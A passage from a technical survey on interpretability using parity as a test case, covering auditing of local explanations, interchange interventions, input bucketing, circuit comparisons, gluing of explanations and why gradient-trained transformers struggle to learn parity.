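Suppose the company gives false explanations of 40-bit parity, claiming that the same 20 features always determine the output. With 10,000 applicants, the auditor can expect about 48 pairs who agree on those 20 features. About half of these pairs will have different outputs, and any one of those disproves the claim. Catching a blatant lie can therefore take much less data than measuring how accurate each explanation is. But if the company claimed 40 features out of 80, a sample of the same size would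 almost certainly contain no two applicants who agree on all 40.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even query access would help a great deal, because an auditor could choose inputs inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up, so the region's size would no longer matter. On parity, if a rule leaves out a feature, an auditor can disprove it with one query by flipping that feature in x.

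A global rule is much easier to audit, even without queries, because every input in the sample tests it. If a company claims that its model computes parity and the claim is wrong on at least 5% of inputs, 90 random inputs will reveal an error with 99% probability, however many features the model has.

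## Can the inner workings of a network be explained region by region?

An explanation can predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network computes them. A network for three-bit parity might combine x1 and x2 and then x3, start with x2 and x3, or count the ones, and its truth table would be the same in each case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, therefore test explanations by changing a network's internal state while it runs. Many explanations fit only some inputs, so researchers have started to divide the inputs into regions and explain the network's inner workings on each.

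### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is the claim that parts of a network play the roles of the variables in a simpler causal model. An introduction on the Stanford AI Lab's blog, by researchers who developed the approach, uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two numbers to get S, keeps the third as w, and then adds S and w. To test this, we run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. We then run the base again, but replace the internal state we think holds S with its value from the source's run. If we are right, the output should change as it does when we make the same replacement in the simpler model.

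| Run | S | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source: 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base with S from the source | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Base with w from the source | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If the network outputs 14 after the first swap, that is some evidence that the state holds S. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the network and the simple model give the same output after the swap:

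$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\bigl[N_{s\to b} = H_{s\to b}\bigr],$$

where D is a set of base-source pairs, N_{s→b} is the network's output on b with the state copied from s, and H_{s→b} is the simple model's output after the matching swap.

Swaps can expose errors that no truth table can. Suppose we think a state in a three-bit parity network holds x1 ⊕ x2, but it holds only x1. With base 000 and source 110, x1 ⊕ x2 is 0 in both, so our model predicts that the swap won't change the output. But the output changes from 0 to 1, because x1 differs between the base and the source. The prediction is right only when x2 is the same in both, which happens in half of all pairs, so the IIA is 1/2.

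*PLOT* (2026), a paper on finding such matches, notes that a high IIA supports the match on the tested pairs without establishing an exact abstraction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds that IIA is an average over a chosen set of inputs and swaps, so a test that swaps a few variables at a time supports a different claim from one that swaps many. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 random tests measure IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This guarantee fails if researchers check the result repeatedly during testing and stop when they like it.

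Networks rarely store a variable in a single unit. A common search method, distributed alignment search, therefore adjusts a set of directions in a layer's activity until the results of swaps along those directions match the simple model as often as possible.

### Different models for different inputs

An IIA of 0.7 could mean that the simple model is mostly right, or that it is misleading but happens to pass many tests. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) address this ambiguity in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* by using different simple models for different inputs.

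They first trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, models with a partial sum such as x + y fitted some of the swaps, but none fitted all. They concluded that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

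A combined causal model has a list of regions and a simple model for each. For example, it might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when x is larger. Adding all three at once is the trivial model, which passes every test because it specifies no intermediate steps.

There is therefore a trade-off between two quantities. Faithfulness is the IIA within the regions, and strength is the share of inputs that have a non-trivial model. If we give every input the trivial model, faithfulness is perfect and strength is zero. Pîslar and colleagues fix a minimum faithfulness and look for the strongest combination that reaches it, using a greedy procedure:

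1. For each simple model, test every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 1/2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by their total score and add them to a region in that order, as long as the average score of the pairs in the region stays at or above the minimum.
3. Keep the model with the largest region, set its inputs aside, and repeat with the other models and inputs.
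4. Give any remaining inputs the trivial model.

Their second task is Boolean. The network receives an expression of the form

N1(N2(X) B N3(Y)),

where X and Y are true or false, B is AND or OR, and each N either negates what follows or does nothing. These six two-way choices give 64 inputs, and the trained network gets all of them right. It might work from the inside out, or it might first push the outer negation inwards by De Morgan's laws, which turn NOT (X AND Y) into (NOT X) OR (NOT Y). Pîslar and colleagues made a separate simple model for each intermediate value that either method would produce, and tested them at layer 10.

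| Simple models | Inputs covered at full faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Any one of the models below | at most 50% |
| X or N2, combined with N2(X) | 75% |
| N2, combined with N1(N2(X)) | 88% |

When they lowered the minimum faithfulness to 0.8, each single model already covered all 64 inputs, so combining them made no difference.

### What an idle state would score

An idle state, meaning one that has no influence on the output, gives a baseline for the coverage figures. Swapping it never changes the output, which is what the simple model predicts whenever the base and the source have the same value of the model's variable. If that variable is X, the 32 inputs with X true pass every test among themselves, so an idle state covers half of the inputs at full faithfulness.

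We can give the other 32 inputs a model whose variable is N2(X). N2(X) is true for 16 of these inputs, and those 16 also pass every test among themselves. Two idle states can therefore cover 75% of the inputs, the same as the first combination in the table. The second combination covers eight more inputs than this baseline.

The states that Pîslar and colleagues found are probably not idle. An idle state for these variables would have an IIA of about 0.75 on all 64 inputs, because half of the swaps keep the variable's value, and in half of the rest, the other side of the AND or OR determines the result. The single models reached at least 0.8. But full faithfulness on a region is strong evidence only if the region contains pairs for which the simple model predicts a change.

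The procedure also never tests swaps between regions. It returns each region as a list of inputs, which is enough for 64 inputs that we can try one by one. For larger tasks, we would need a rule that assigns new inputs to regions.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such a rule. They draw an interchangeability graph, in which every input is a point and a line joins two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. A simple model is fully faithful on a set of inputs if every pair in the set has a line. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard in general, so they grow sets greedily from the ten best-connected inputs and accept a set if it has at least 98% of the possible lines. They call these sets buckets. The method has four steps:

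1. Choose a task that the network does reliably, and keep only the inputs that it gets right.
2. Find an internal state that seems to match a variable of the simple model.
3. Draw the graph, and separate the well-explained buckets from the remaining inputs.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input.

The last step guards against a problem like the one Asiaee describes. A bucket we chose because its swaps succeeded will look better on those swaps than on new ones. The classifier can also show what the inputs in a bucket have in common.

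Li and colleagues tested the method on a function they knew. They trained GPT-2-small on sequences of six tokens, t0 to t5, with the correct output

(o1 AND o2) OR o3,

where o1 means that t2 and t4 differ, o2 that t0 and t5 differ, and o3 that t1 and t3 are equal. The network learned this with 99.7% accuracy. They then pretended to know nothing about the intermediate steps and searched for a state that held the output. One state in layer 7 had an IIA of about 0.78.

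The graph showed why the match was partial. For nearly all inputs in the well-explained bucket, o1 AND o2 was false, so the output was o3. For the rest, o1 AND o2 was true. A later search found that this state held o3.

We can check that this accounts for the score. Suppose the state holds exactly o3, and o1, o2 and o3 are independent fair coins. If the source's o3 is 1, the network and the simple model both return 1. If the source's o3 is 0, the two agree only when o1 AND o2 has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability 5/8. The IIA should then be 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 0.81, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

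They next treated o1 AND o2 as a single variable and repeated the procedure. An earlier state, in layer 5, partly matched this variable, and o1 was false throughout the well-explained bucket. They therefore split the variable into o1 and o2, which completed the formula. The result also rules out (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), a formula with the same truth table but different intermediate steps.

### Two larger language models

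Li and colleagues then applied the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model from Google. Each prompt contained ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. In the simple model, the network finds the position of the right sentence and then looks up the name there. Only 24% of pairs had a line in the graph. Most of the questions in the well-explained bucket were about the first three sentences or the last one. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in the middle by inspecting each position, while Li and colleagues found it directly from the graph.

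A classifier that used only the sentence's position picked out a bucket with an IIA of 90% and with 81% of the possible lines present. The second figure is lower because a line requires both swaps to succeed. An idle state would pass only when both questions were about the same position, which is the case for roughly a quarter of the pairs in this bucket, so these results are good evidence for the simple model. A classifier that used features of the network's internal state reached 98% and 97%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network encodes the boundary, though a classifier can also raise its score by choosing a smaller bucket.

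In the third test, Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for a state that held a city's language separately from its country, continent and other properties. The best state had an IIA of only 14.3%. The graph contained one bucket of mainly English-speaking cities and one of mainly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a large remainder with very low IIA. Li and colleagues concluded that the state separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general.

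The two figures of 98% are weaker evidence than they look. If we swap the language state between two English-speaking cities, the simple model predicts no change, so a state that had no effect on the answer would also score well. The low score on swaps between languages is more informative, because there the simple model predicts that the answer will change.

Li and colleagues state two main limits. The method needs a task and a simple model to start from, so it can only improve an existing guess about how a network works. They also mostly tested models with one variable at a time. When several variables interact, small errors may add up until no large bucket remains.

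### What bucketing does on parity

Li and colleagues didn't test parity, but we can work out what would happen. Let the output be o1 ⊕ o2 ⊕ o3. Suppose again that a state holds only o3, while in our simple model it holds the output. After a swap, the network returns the base's o1 ⊕ o2 XORed with the source's o3, while the simple model returns the source's output.

| c in the base | c in the source | Network returns | Simple model predicts |
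|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | source's o3 | source's o3 |
| 0 | 1 | source's o3 | NOT source's o3 |
| 1 | 0 | NOT source's o3 | source's o3 |
| 1 | 1 | NOT source's o3 | NOT source's o3 |

The swap succeeds exactly when c is the same in both inputs. The graph therefore has two perfect buckets with no lines between them. In one, the output is o3, and in the other, it is NOT o3. Compare this with the earlier function, for a state that also holds only o3:

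| | (o1 AND o2) OR o3 | o1 ⊕ o2 ⊕ o3 |
|---|---|---|
| IIA over all inputs | about 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Size of the two buckets | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Output in each bucket | o3; always 1 | o3; NOT o3 |
| Question that separates them | is o1 AND o2 true? | is o1 ⊕ o2 true? |

The buckets for parity are perfectly clean, but assigning an input to one requires computing an XOR. The boundary is now the difficult part instead of the rules, as it was when we let pieces have any shape. In the fourth step, a logistic regression on the values of o1, o2 and o3 would predict the bucket no better than chance. On 20-bit parity, a state that holds only the last bit also gives two buckets, but the boundary between them is parity on the other 19 bits.

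We might stop before drawing the graph, because Li and colleagues advise that a state with chance-level IIA is probably uninformative, and here the IIA is exactly at chance. An idle state would have the same IIA and would also give two perfect buckets, one for each output, since a swap that changes nothing succeeds whenever the two outputs are equal. We can tell the two cases apart by looking at the outputs within a bucket, which are all the same if the state is idle but include both values if it holds o3. In the o3 case, each swap also changes the output when the simple model predicts it.

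The boundary depends on which state we find. If a state holds o1 ⊕ o2, the buckets are o3 = 0 and o3 = 1, which are easy to describe. In general, if a state holds the parity of some of the bits, the boundary is the parity of the others. For 20 bits, at least one of these two parities must involve ten or more bits.

Bucketing is more promising if we turn each boundary into a new variable, as Li and colleagues did with o1 AND o2. Suppose a network reads 20 bits in order and updates a running parity. The first round could split the output into the last bit and the parity of the other 19, the second could split that parity in turn, and so on. After 19 rounds, we would have a chain of 19 XORs, which is the short global rule. The search is hard because a state that holds a single bit has chance-level IIA in every round. A researcher who already suspects a running parity can test for it directly,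 without bucketing, and states that hold it would have an IIA of 1.

### Do different regions use different mechanisms?

Even if we can divide the inputs neatly into regions, the network may not work differently in each one. Researchers often study this with circuits, which are small subsets of a network's components and connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the rest is switched off.

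In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found evidence that a single task can involve several mechanisms. They made variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to a sentence about two people, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other in 43 pairs, only one of the two circuits did in 86, and neither did in 7.

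An ordinary circuit search can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of arithmetic problems and questions about which object was in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full network, this mixed circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the circuits they had found for each task alone. But it was mostly a union of those two circuits, and the arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on the box questions.

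They therefore propose grouping the inputs by which connections matter most for each one before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, this mostly separated the variants. In the remaining pairs, the groups' circuits showed no consistently clearer pattern than circuits from random groups.

Circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task that requires only copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found for one group also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits'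 performance. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look different but perform the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in computation, they trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests detected the difference.

Whether two regions look alike also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, another 2026 paper, measures how often inputs of one task reuse the same parts of a network. It reports a median of 88.6% or 78.4% for large components, depending on the method, but the individual neurons mostly differ from input to input. A better way to compare regions is to apply each region's explanation to the others, as Rai and Bayat Makou and their colleagues did.

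### Can local explanations always be combined?

Suppose we have an explanation for every region, and the explanations agree wherever the regions overlap. If each explanation is a table of inputs and outputs, we can always combine the tables into a single function, because no input gets two different outputs. For 20-bit parity, we can combine about a million one-row tables into the full truth table, and the only problem with the result is its size.

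This works only if the tables list every feature that matters. Suppose the function is the XOR of x1 and x2, and a reader sees only x1. The output is x1 where x2 = 0 and NOT x1 where x2 = 1. Each rule is exact on its own region, and the regions don't overlap, but no rule about x1 alone is right on both. Showing the reader x2 solves the problem.

Explanations of inner workings can fail to combine in a less obvious way. In *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, Wang (2026) studies systems with internal states that, at each step, receive an input, produce an output and move to their next state. An explanation consists of a second, usually simpler, system of this kind and a translation of the first system's states into the second's. Translating and then taking a step must give the same result as taking a step and then translating. Wang also includes a "judge" that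 specifies which inputs and outputs look the same to the reader.

Two explanations count as the same if they predict the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. With this definition, Wang proves separation, which means that if two explanations agree on every region, and the regions cover the whole system, then the two explanations agree everywhere. This holds because we compare predictions one starting state at a time, and every starting state is in some region.

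Gluing holds when local explanations that agree on their overlaps always come from a single global explanation. Wang shows that gluing can fail, using a four-state system whose two inputs, a and b, look the same to the reader.

| State | After input a | After input b |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | output 0, stay in s0 | output 0, go to s2 |
| s1 | output 1, stay in s1 | output 1, stay in s1 |
| s2 | output 1, go to s1 | output 1, go to s1 |
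| s3 | output 1, stay in s3 | output 1, go to s2 |

The first region contains s0, s1 and s2. Its explanation is a machine with two states. One state represents s0 and outputs 0 forever, and the other represents s1 and s2 and outputs 1 forever. The second region contains s1, s2 and s3, and its explanation is a machine with one state that outputs 1 forever. The regions overlap in s1 and s2, where both explanations predict 1 forever, so they are compatible.

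Suppose that a global explanation matches both. From s0, the explanation must make the same move after a or b, because the reader can't tell them apart. Since b leads to s2, this move must end in the translation of s2. The first explanation predicts 0 forever from s0, so the translation of s2 must output 0 forever. From s3, b also leads to s2, and the second explanation predicts 1 forever, so the translation of s2 must output 1 forever. No state can do both, so there is no global explanation.

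The argument is correct, but it depends on a permissive definition. The first explanation predicts that the system outputs 0 forever from s0. But if the first input is b, the system outputs 0 and then 1, whatever the second input is. Wang's definition allows this mismatch because a state can have one translation before a step and another after it. So s2 is translated as a state that outputs 1 forever when the system starts there, but as one that outputs 0 forever when the system arrives from s0. If each state could have only one translation, the first region would have no valid explanation that merges a and b, and the counterexample would disappear. In the slides for a talk, *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems* (2026), Wang warns that small changes to the definitions give different results.

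### Approximate explanations

Local explanations are rarely exact in practice, and tolerating errors makes them harder to combine. Suppose the output is a point in the plane, and three regions each contain one input. The inputs look the same to the reader, so a global explanation must give the same answer for all three. If the correct outputs are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, the midpoint of a side is at distance 1 from two of the corners. The best single answer for all three is the centre, which is about 1.15 from each corner. With an error tolerance of 1.1, one answer can therefore work for any two of the regions, but not for all three.

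For explanations without internal states, Wang uses Helly's theorem to show how many regions we need to check together. If the output consists of d numbers and every group of d + 1 regions shares an answer within the tolerance, then all the regions share one. Checking pairs is therefore enough when the output is a single number, as with a Boolean function. In another talk, *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability* (2026), Wang leaves open how often local explanations of real models fail to combine.

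## Do trained networks behave like parity, and can their rule be read off?

Most of the evidence suggests that trained networks rarely compute anything like parity, partly because parity is very hard to learn with the usual training method. If they never did, the limits of local explanations would matter little in practice.

### Finding a hidden parity

Researchers train neural networks by gradient descent, which means measuring the network's error on some examples, working out how the error changes with each weight, and moving all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a network this way on the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10n units, enough to represent every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew,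 and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

The trouble is that the gradient hardly depends on which parity is the target. Let p(x) be the network's output and ∇p(x) its gradient with respect to the weights. If we use squared error and write the target as the product χ_S, the only part of the average gradient that involves S is E[χ_S(x)∇p(x)], apart from its sign. This is a Fourier coefficient of ∇p, so its squared length, summed over all 2^n possible subsets, equals the mean squared length of ∇p. If that mean is at most G², then

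$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S \bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\nabla p(x)]\bigr\rVert^2 \le \frac{G^2}{2^n}.$$

With 30 bits, the squared signal about the target is on average less than a billionth of G². Sampling noise hides this signal unless each step averages over roughly a billion examples. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't remove the problem.

Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in 30 unknowns that show which bits belong to the subset. Forty random examples contain enough information to determine the subset more than 99.9% of the time, and a program can then solve the equations almost instantly. The task is also much easier if the subset is known in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can learn parity on all the bits.

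The small signal doesn't quite prove that gradient descent must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs. The formal impossibility results assume that the learner sees only averaged gradients with a small error.

They also depend on how the inputs are distributed. In *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, Takhanov (2025) extends the bound to many other classes of functions and stresses that the gradient can become informative if the input distribution changes. For example, suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.01 and the target is the parity of 20 of them. Each of those 20 bits then has a correlation of about 0.18 with the output, and every other bit has none. If each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, all the correlations would be zero.

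Small subsets are easier too, because there are fewer of them. If we know the target involves exactly three of 30 bits, only 4,060 parities are possible, and the bound rises from G²/2^30 to G²/4,060. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that a variety of networks do learn parities on k of n bits, in about n^O(k) steps on small instances. Accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The paper's analysis shows that training gradually strengthens the right features long before the error falls, so the networks are not searching blindly, even though the flat accuracy makes it look that way.

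Intermediate answers make an even bigger difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k pictures of lines and asked for the parity of the number that slope upwards. When they also trained part of the network to judge each line separately, it learned far faster, and the gap grew quickly with k. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar contrast for parities whose size grows in proportion to n. Without intermediate supervision, no iterative algorithm with polynomially many samples and queries does better than chance, but a curriculum with about log₂ k stages succeeds. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer model first learns a hidden parity with the steps written out, and training then removes the steps one by one until the model gives the answer directly.

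### Functions that change with every bit

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a further difficulty with parity, even when they don't have to search for a subset. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, called attention, and then processes the result.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer of this standard kind computes parity at every input length. Each bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator and the denominator of an attention average, so the average is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The remaining processing has a fixed size, so the output depends only on the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials. By a known theorem, the average sensitivity of such a function, meaning the number of single-bit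 flips that change its output, averaged over all inputs, grows no faster than about √n. Majority reaches this rate, with an average sensitivity of about 8 on 101 bits, while parity's is 101.

Two layers are enough in principle to compute parity, but the earlier two- and three-layer constructions rely on impractical assumptions, such as position codes that depend on input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that avoids these assumptions.

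A transformer that can represent parity may still be hard to reach by training. Hahn and Rofin (2024) ask in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* what happens to a trained transformer's output if we nudge all its weights slightly in a random direction. They call the mean squared change the sharpness. For outputs of ±1 and very long inputs, they prove that even the tiniest nudges give a sharpness of at least about

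$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n},$$

apart from a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For majority this tends to zero. For parity it is 1, which is also the squared error of a model that outputs 0 on every input.

Attention averages over n positions, so one bit can change the average by only about 1/n. To flip the output, the network must magnify that difference. Layer normalisation, which divides a vector of activations by its spread, can do this when the spread is very small. But then a slight change to the weights greatly changes the spread, and therefore the magnification.

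Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and two simpler functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on random ten-bit functions, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap was larger with less data. So when the data don't determine the function, a transformer tends to learn one that is further from parity than a random function is.

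The theorem applies only in the limit of very long inputs, and only to encoders, in which every position attends to all the others. Most language models are decoders, in which positions don't attend to later ones. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) bound the error on new inputs for an idealised learner that prefers flat solutions. The bound's main sharpness term grows with the number of Fourier terms times the cube of their order. Parity has only one Fourier term, but it is of the highest possible order, so the bound is large. This supports Hahn and Rofin's result but isn't a second proof of it, because the error can be small even when its upper bound is large.

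Both papers find that the problem largely disappears if the model writes out a running parity. Each step then needs only the previous result and one new bit, and Hahn and Rofin measured low sharpness even at lengths around 300. Lintilhac and Shaikh's bound grows linearly with length when the model works this way, instead of exponentially when it must answer at once. A language model can therefore compute a long parity through many steps that each have a short explanation, but explaining its final answer in terms of the original bits would still require all of them.

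### The order of interactions in language models

These results describe what transformers tend to learn. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used a method called *SPEX* to measure what some language models had learned. They take one text, mask some of its words and record the model's output, such as its score for positive sentiment. Repeating this with other selections of words gives a function of n bits, one per word, whose Fourier expansion shows how much the words matter alone and in groups. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for instance, "never" and "fails" cancel each other, much as two ones do in XOR.

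A text of 100 words has 2^100 possible groups of words. SPEX avoids listing them by choosing masks according to an error-correcting code, so that each large term leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. It used 16,000 to 43,000 model runs per text and looked for terms of order up to about five.

Kang and colleagues used three tasks. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining sentences from several articles, and 100 from DROP, which require operations such as counting and sorting. For short inputs, they also fitted polynomials containing every term up to a given order. The table shows the share of output variance that each fit explained on new random masks.

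| Task and number of features | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | | | 93% |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | | | | 71% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 53% | | | | 63% |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | | | 58% |
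| DROP, 256–511 words | 44% | | | | 48% |

For parity on more than five bits, every entry should be zero. The models clearly don't behave like parity, since single features alone explain between 29% and 84% of the variance. The fits also need few terms: for the longest reviews, SPEX kept 82 on average, fewer than one for every ten words.

The results are less reassuring for DROP, the task where counting matters most. About half of the variance in the longer passages remains unexplained. This could be due to high-order interactions, many small low-order ones, or too few samples. SPEX can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't search for high-order terms.

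*ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), reports that important groups of interacting features usually contain smaller important groups. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the largest terms and removed one feature at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest terms. Parity lacks this structure because it has only one large term.

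This hierarchy lets ProxySPEX fit boosted decision trees to the masked outputs and read the terms off the trees. About 200 terms were enough, and the method needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. Because its trees are greedy, it is also weak on XOR. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do poorly on functions with few terms but no hierarchy, so ProxySPEX would be poorly suited to testing whether a model had learned a parity.

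Later studies also find that a few interactions dominate. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports this for 11 language models, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds the same pattern in 20 randomly chosen inputs for each model and data set. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a model's outputs on masked inputs with little error. But even when there are few interactions, each can involve many variables. Parity, for example, has a single Fourier term that contains every input bit. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* assumes a limit on the order of interactions as a condition of its theory and doesn't measure that limit.

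All these measurements also rely on masking. A text with half its words missing is unlike anything a user would write, and a model might respond more simply to such fragments than to the differences between two complete texts.

### Reading XOR off a trained network

Some networks learn XOR, so we can ask whether inspecting their internals reveals the short global rule that input explanations miss. Gray (2026) studied such a case in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. The task is a cellular automaton, a row of 101 cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value is the parity of its left neighbour L, its own value C and its right neighbour R.

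Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict four steps in a row, but ignored their errors wherever one particular pattern of L, C and R, out of the eight possible, occurred. Training therefore never gave the output for that pattern directly, but a wrong guess still caused errors at later steps, which did count. Predicting the output from similar patterns fails because flipping any one of L, C and R reverses it.

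In 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing output. For the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded after 220 passes. Gray then took two models that were right on every hidden case and fitted a polynomial in L, C and R to their output scores. If a network gives a score of +c when the parity is 1 and −c when it is 0, the polynomial must be

$$-c + 2c(L+C+R) - 4c(LC+LR+CR) + 8c\,LCR.$$

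Gray's coefficients for the products range from −25.3 to 46.1, which fits a c of about 6, so the result looks like XOR. The polynomial's exact fit is not further evidence, because it has eight coefficients for eight patterns and could match any function of three bits. It restates the truth table that the models' perfect accuracy had already established. Gray claims that the models compute XOR, but not that they do so through one particular circuit.

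Other tests do give some evidence about how the network works inside. Gray trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict values from the network's internal states. After the first layer, the probes could partly predict the neighbours' bits, but they predicted the XOR no better than chance until the second layer, where they reached 98.4% accuracy. Switching off the first layer reduced the network's accuracy by 79% to 87%, and switching off the second reduced it by 100%. The first layer apparently gathers the neighbouring bits and the second combines them. This account is short and applies to every input, but Gray already knew the rule and which three cells it used.

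### Many circuits for one XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such an account is unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two slightly noisy bits. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit, so the result doesn't depend on a search method that might miss some.

They used both of the usual strategies. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its units as logic gates. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that correspond to its variables, by swapping internal states as described in the previous section.

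| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| Interpretations as logic gates that match the units' activity exactly | 25 |
| Ways to locate one of two candidate algorithms in the network with an IIA of 1 | 159 |

The two candidate algorithms were

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

and

(A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B).

The two algorithms have the same truth table but compute different intermediate values. For instance, A OR B has the same value on inputs 01 and 10, while A AND NOT B has different values. Both algorithms still passed every swap at several places in the network.

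The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement. Two hidden units are enough for XOR, and this network has six, so many of the circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because even a perfect score on the swap test did not rule out either of two incompatible explanations.

Comparing outputs can't show which of the 85 circuits the network uses, because they all agree on the four Boolean inputs. They may differ on values such as 0.3 or 5, but XOR isn't defined for those values, and the circuit that best matches the network near the Boolean inputs might not match it best further away. Another option is to choose the circuit with the fewest connections, but several circuits can tie, and the network doesn't necessarily use the smallest one.

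Longer parities allow many more explanations. Ignoring the order within each pair, there are three ways to combine three bits with two XORs, and about 8 × 10^21 ways to combine 20 bits with 19. Swaps can distinguish these explanations if the network computes only one set of intermediate values, but a network with spare capacity could compute several.

Gray's result and that of Méloux and colleagues are compatible. In both cases the network's input-output rule is short, exact and unique as a function, but how the network computes it remains open. Any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the output, but the choice among them matters for editing the network, because changing a unit that is essential in one explanation may have no effect if another part does the same job.

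Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that allows prediction or control, or adopting stricter criteria, possibly several at once. On a network this small, one stricter test would be to disable each proposed circuit in turn and check whether the network still computes XOR. If it does, the network has a backup, and a complete explanation would have to include both the disabled circuit and the backup.
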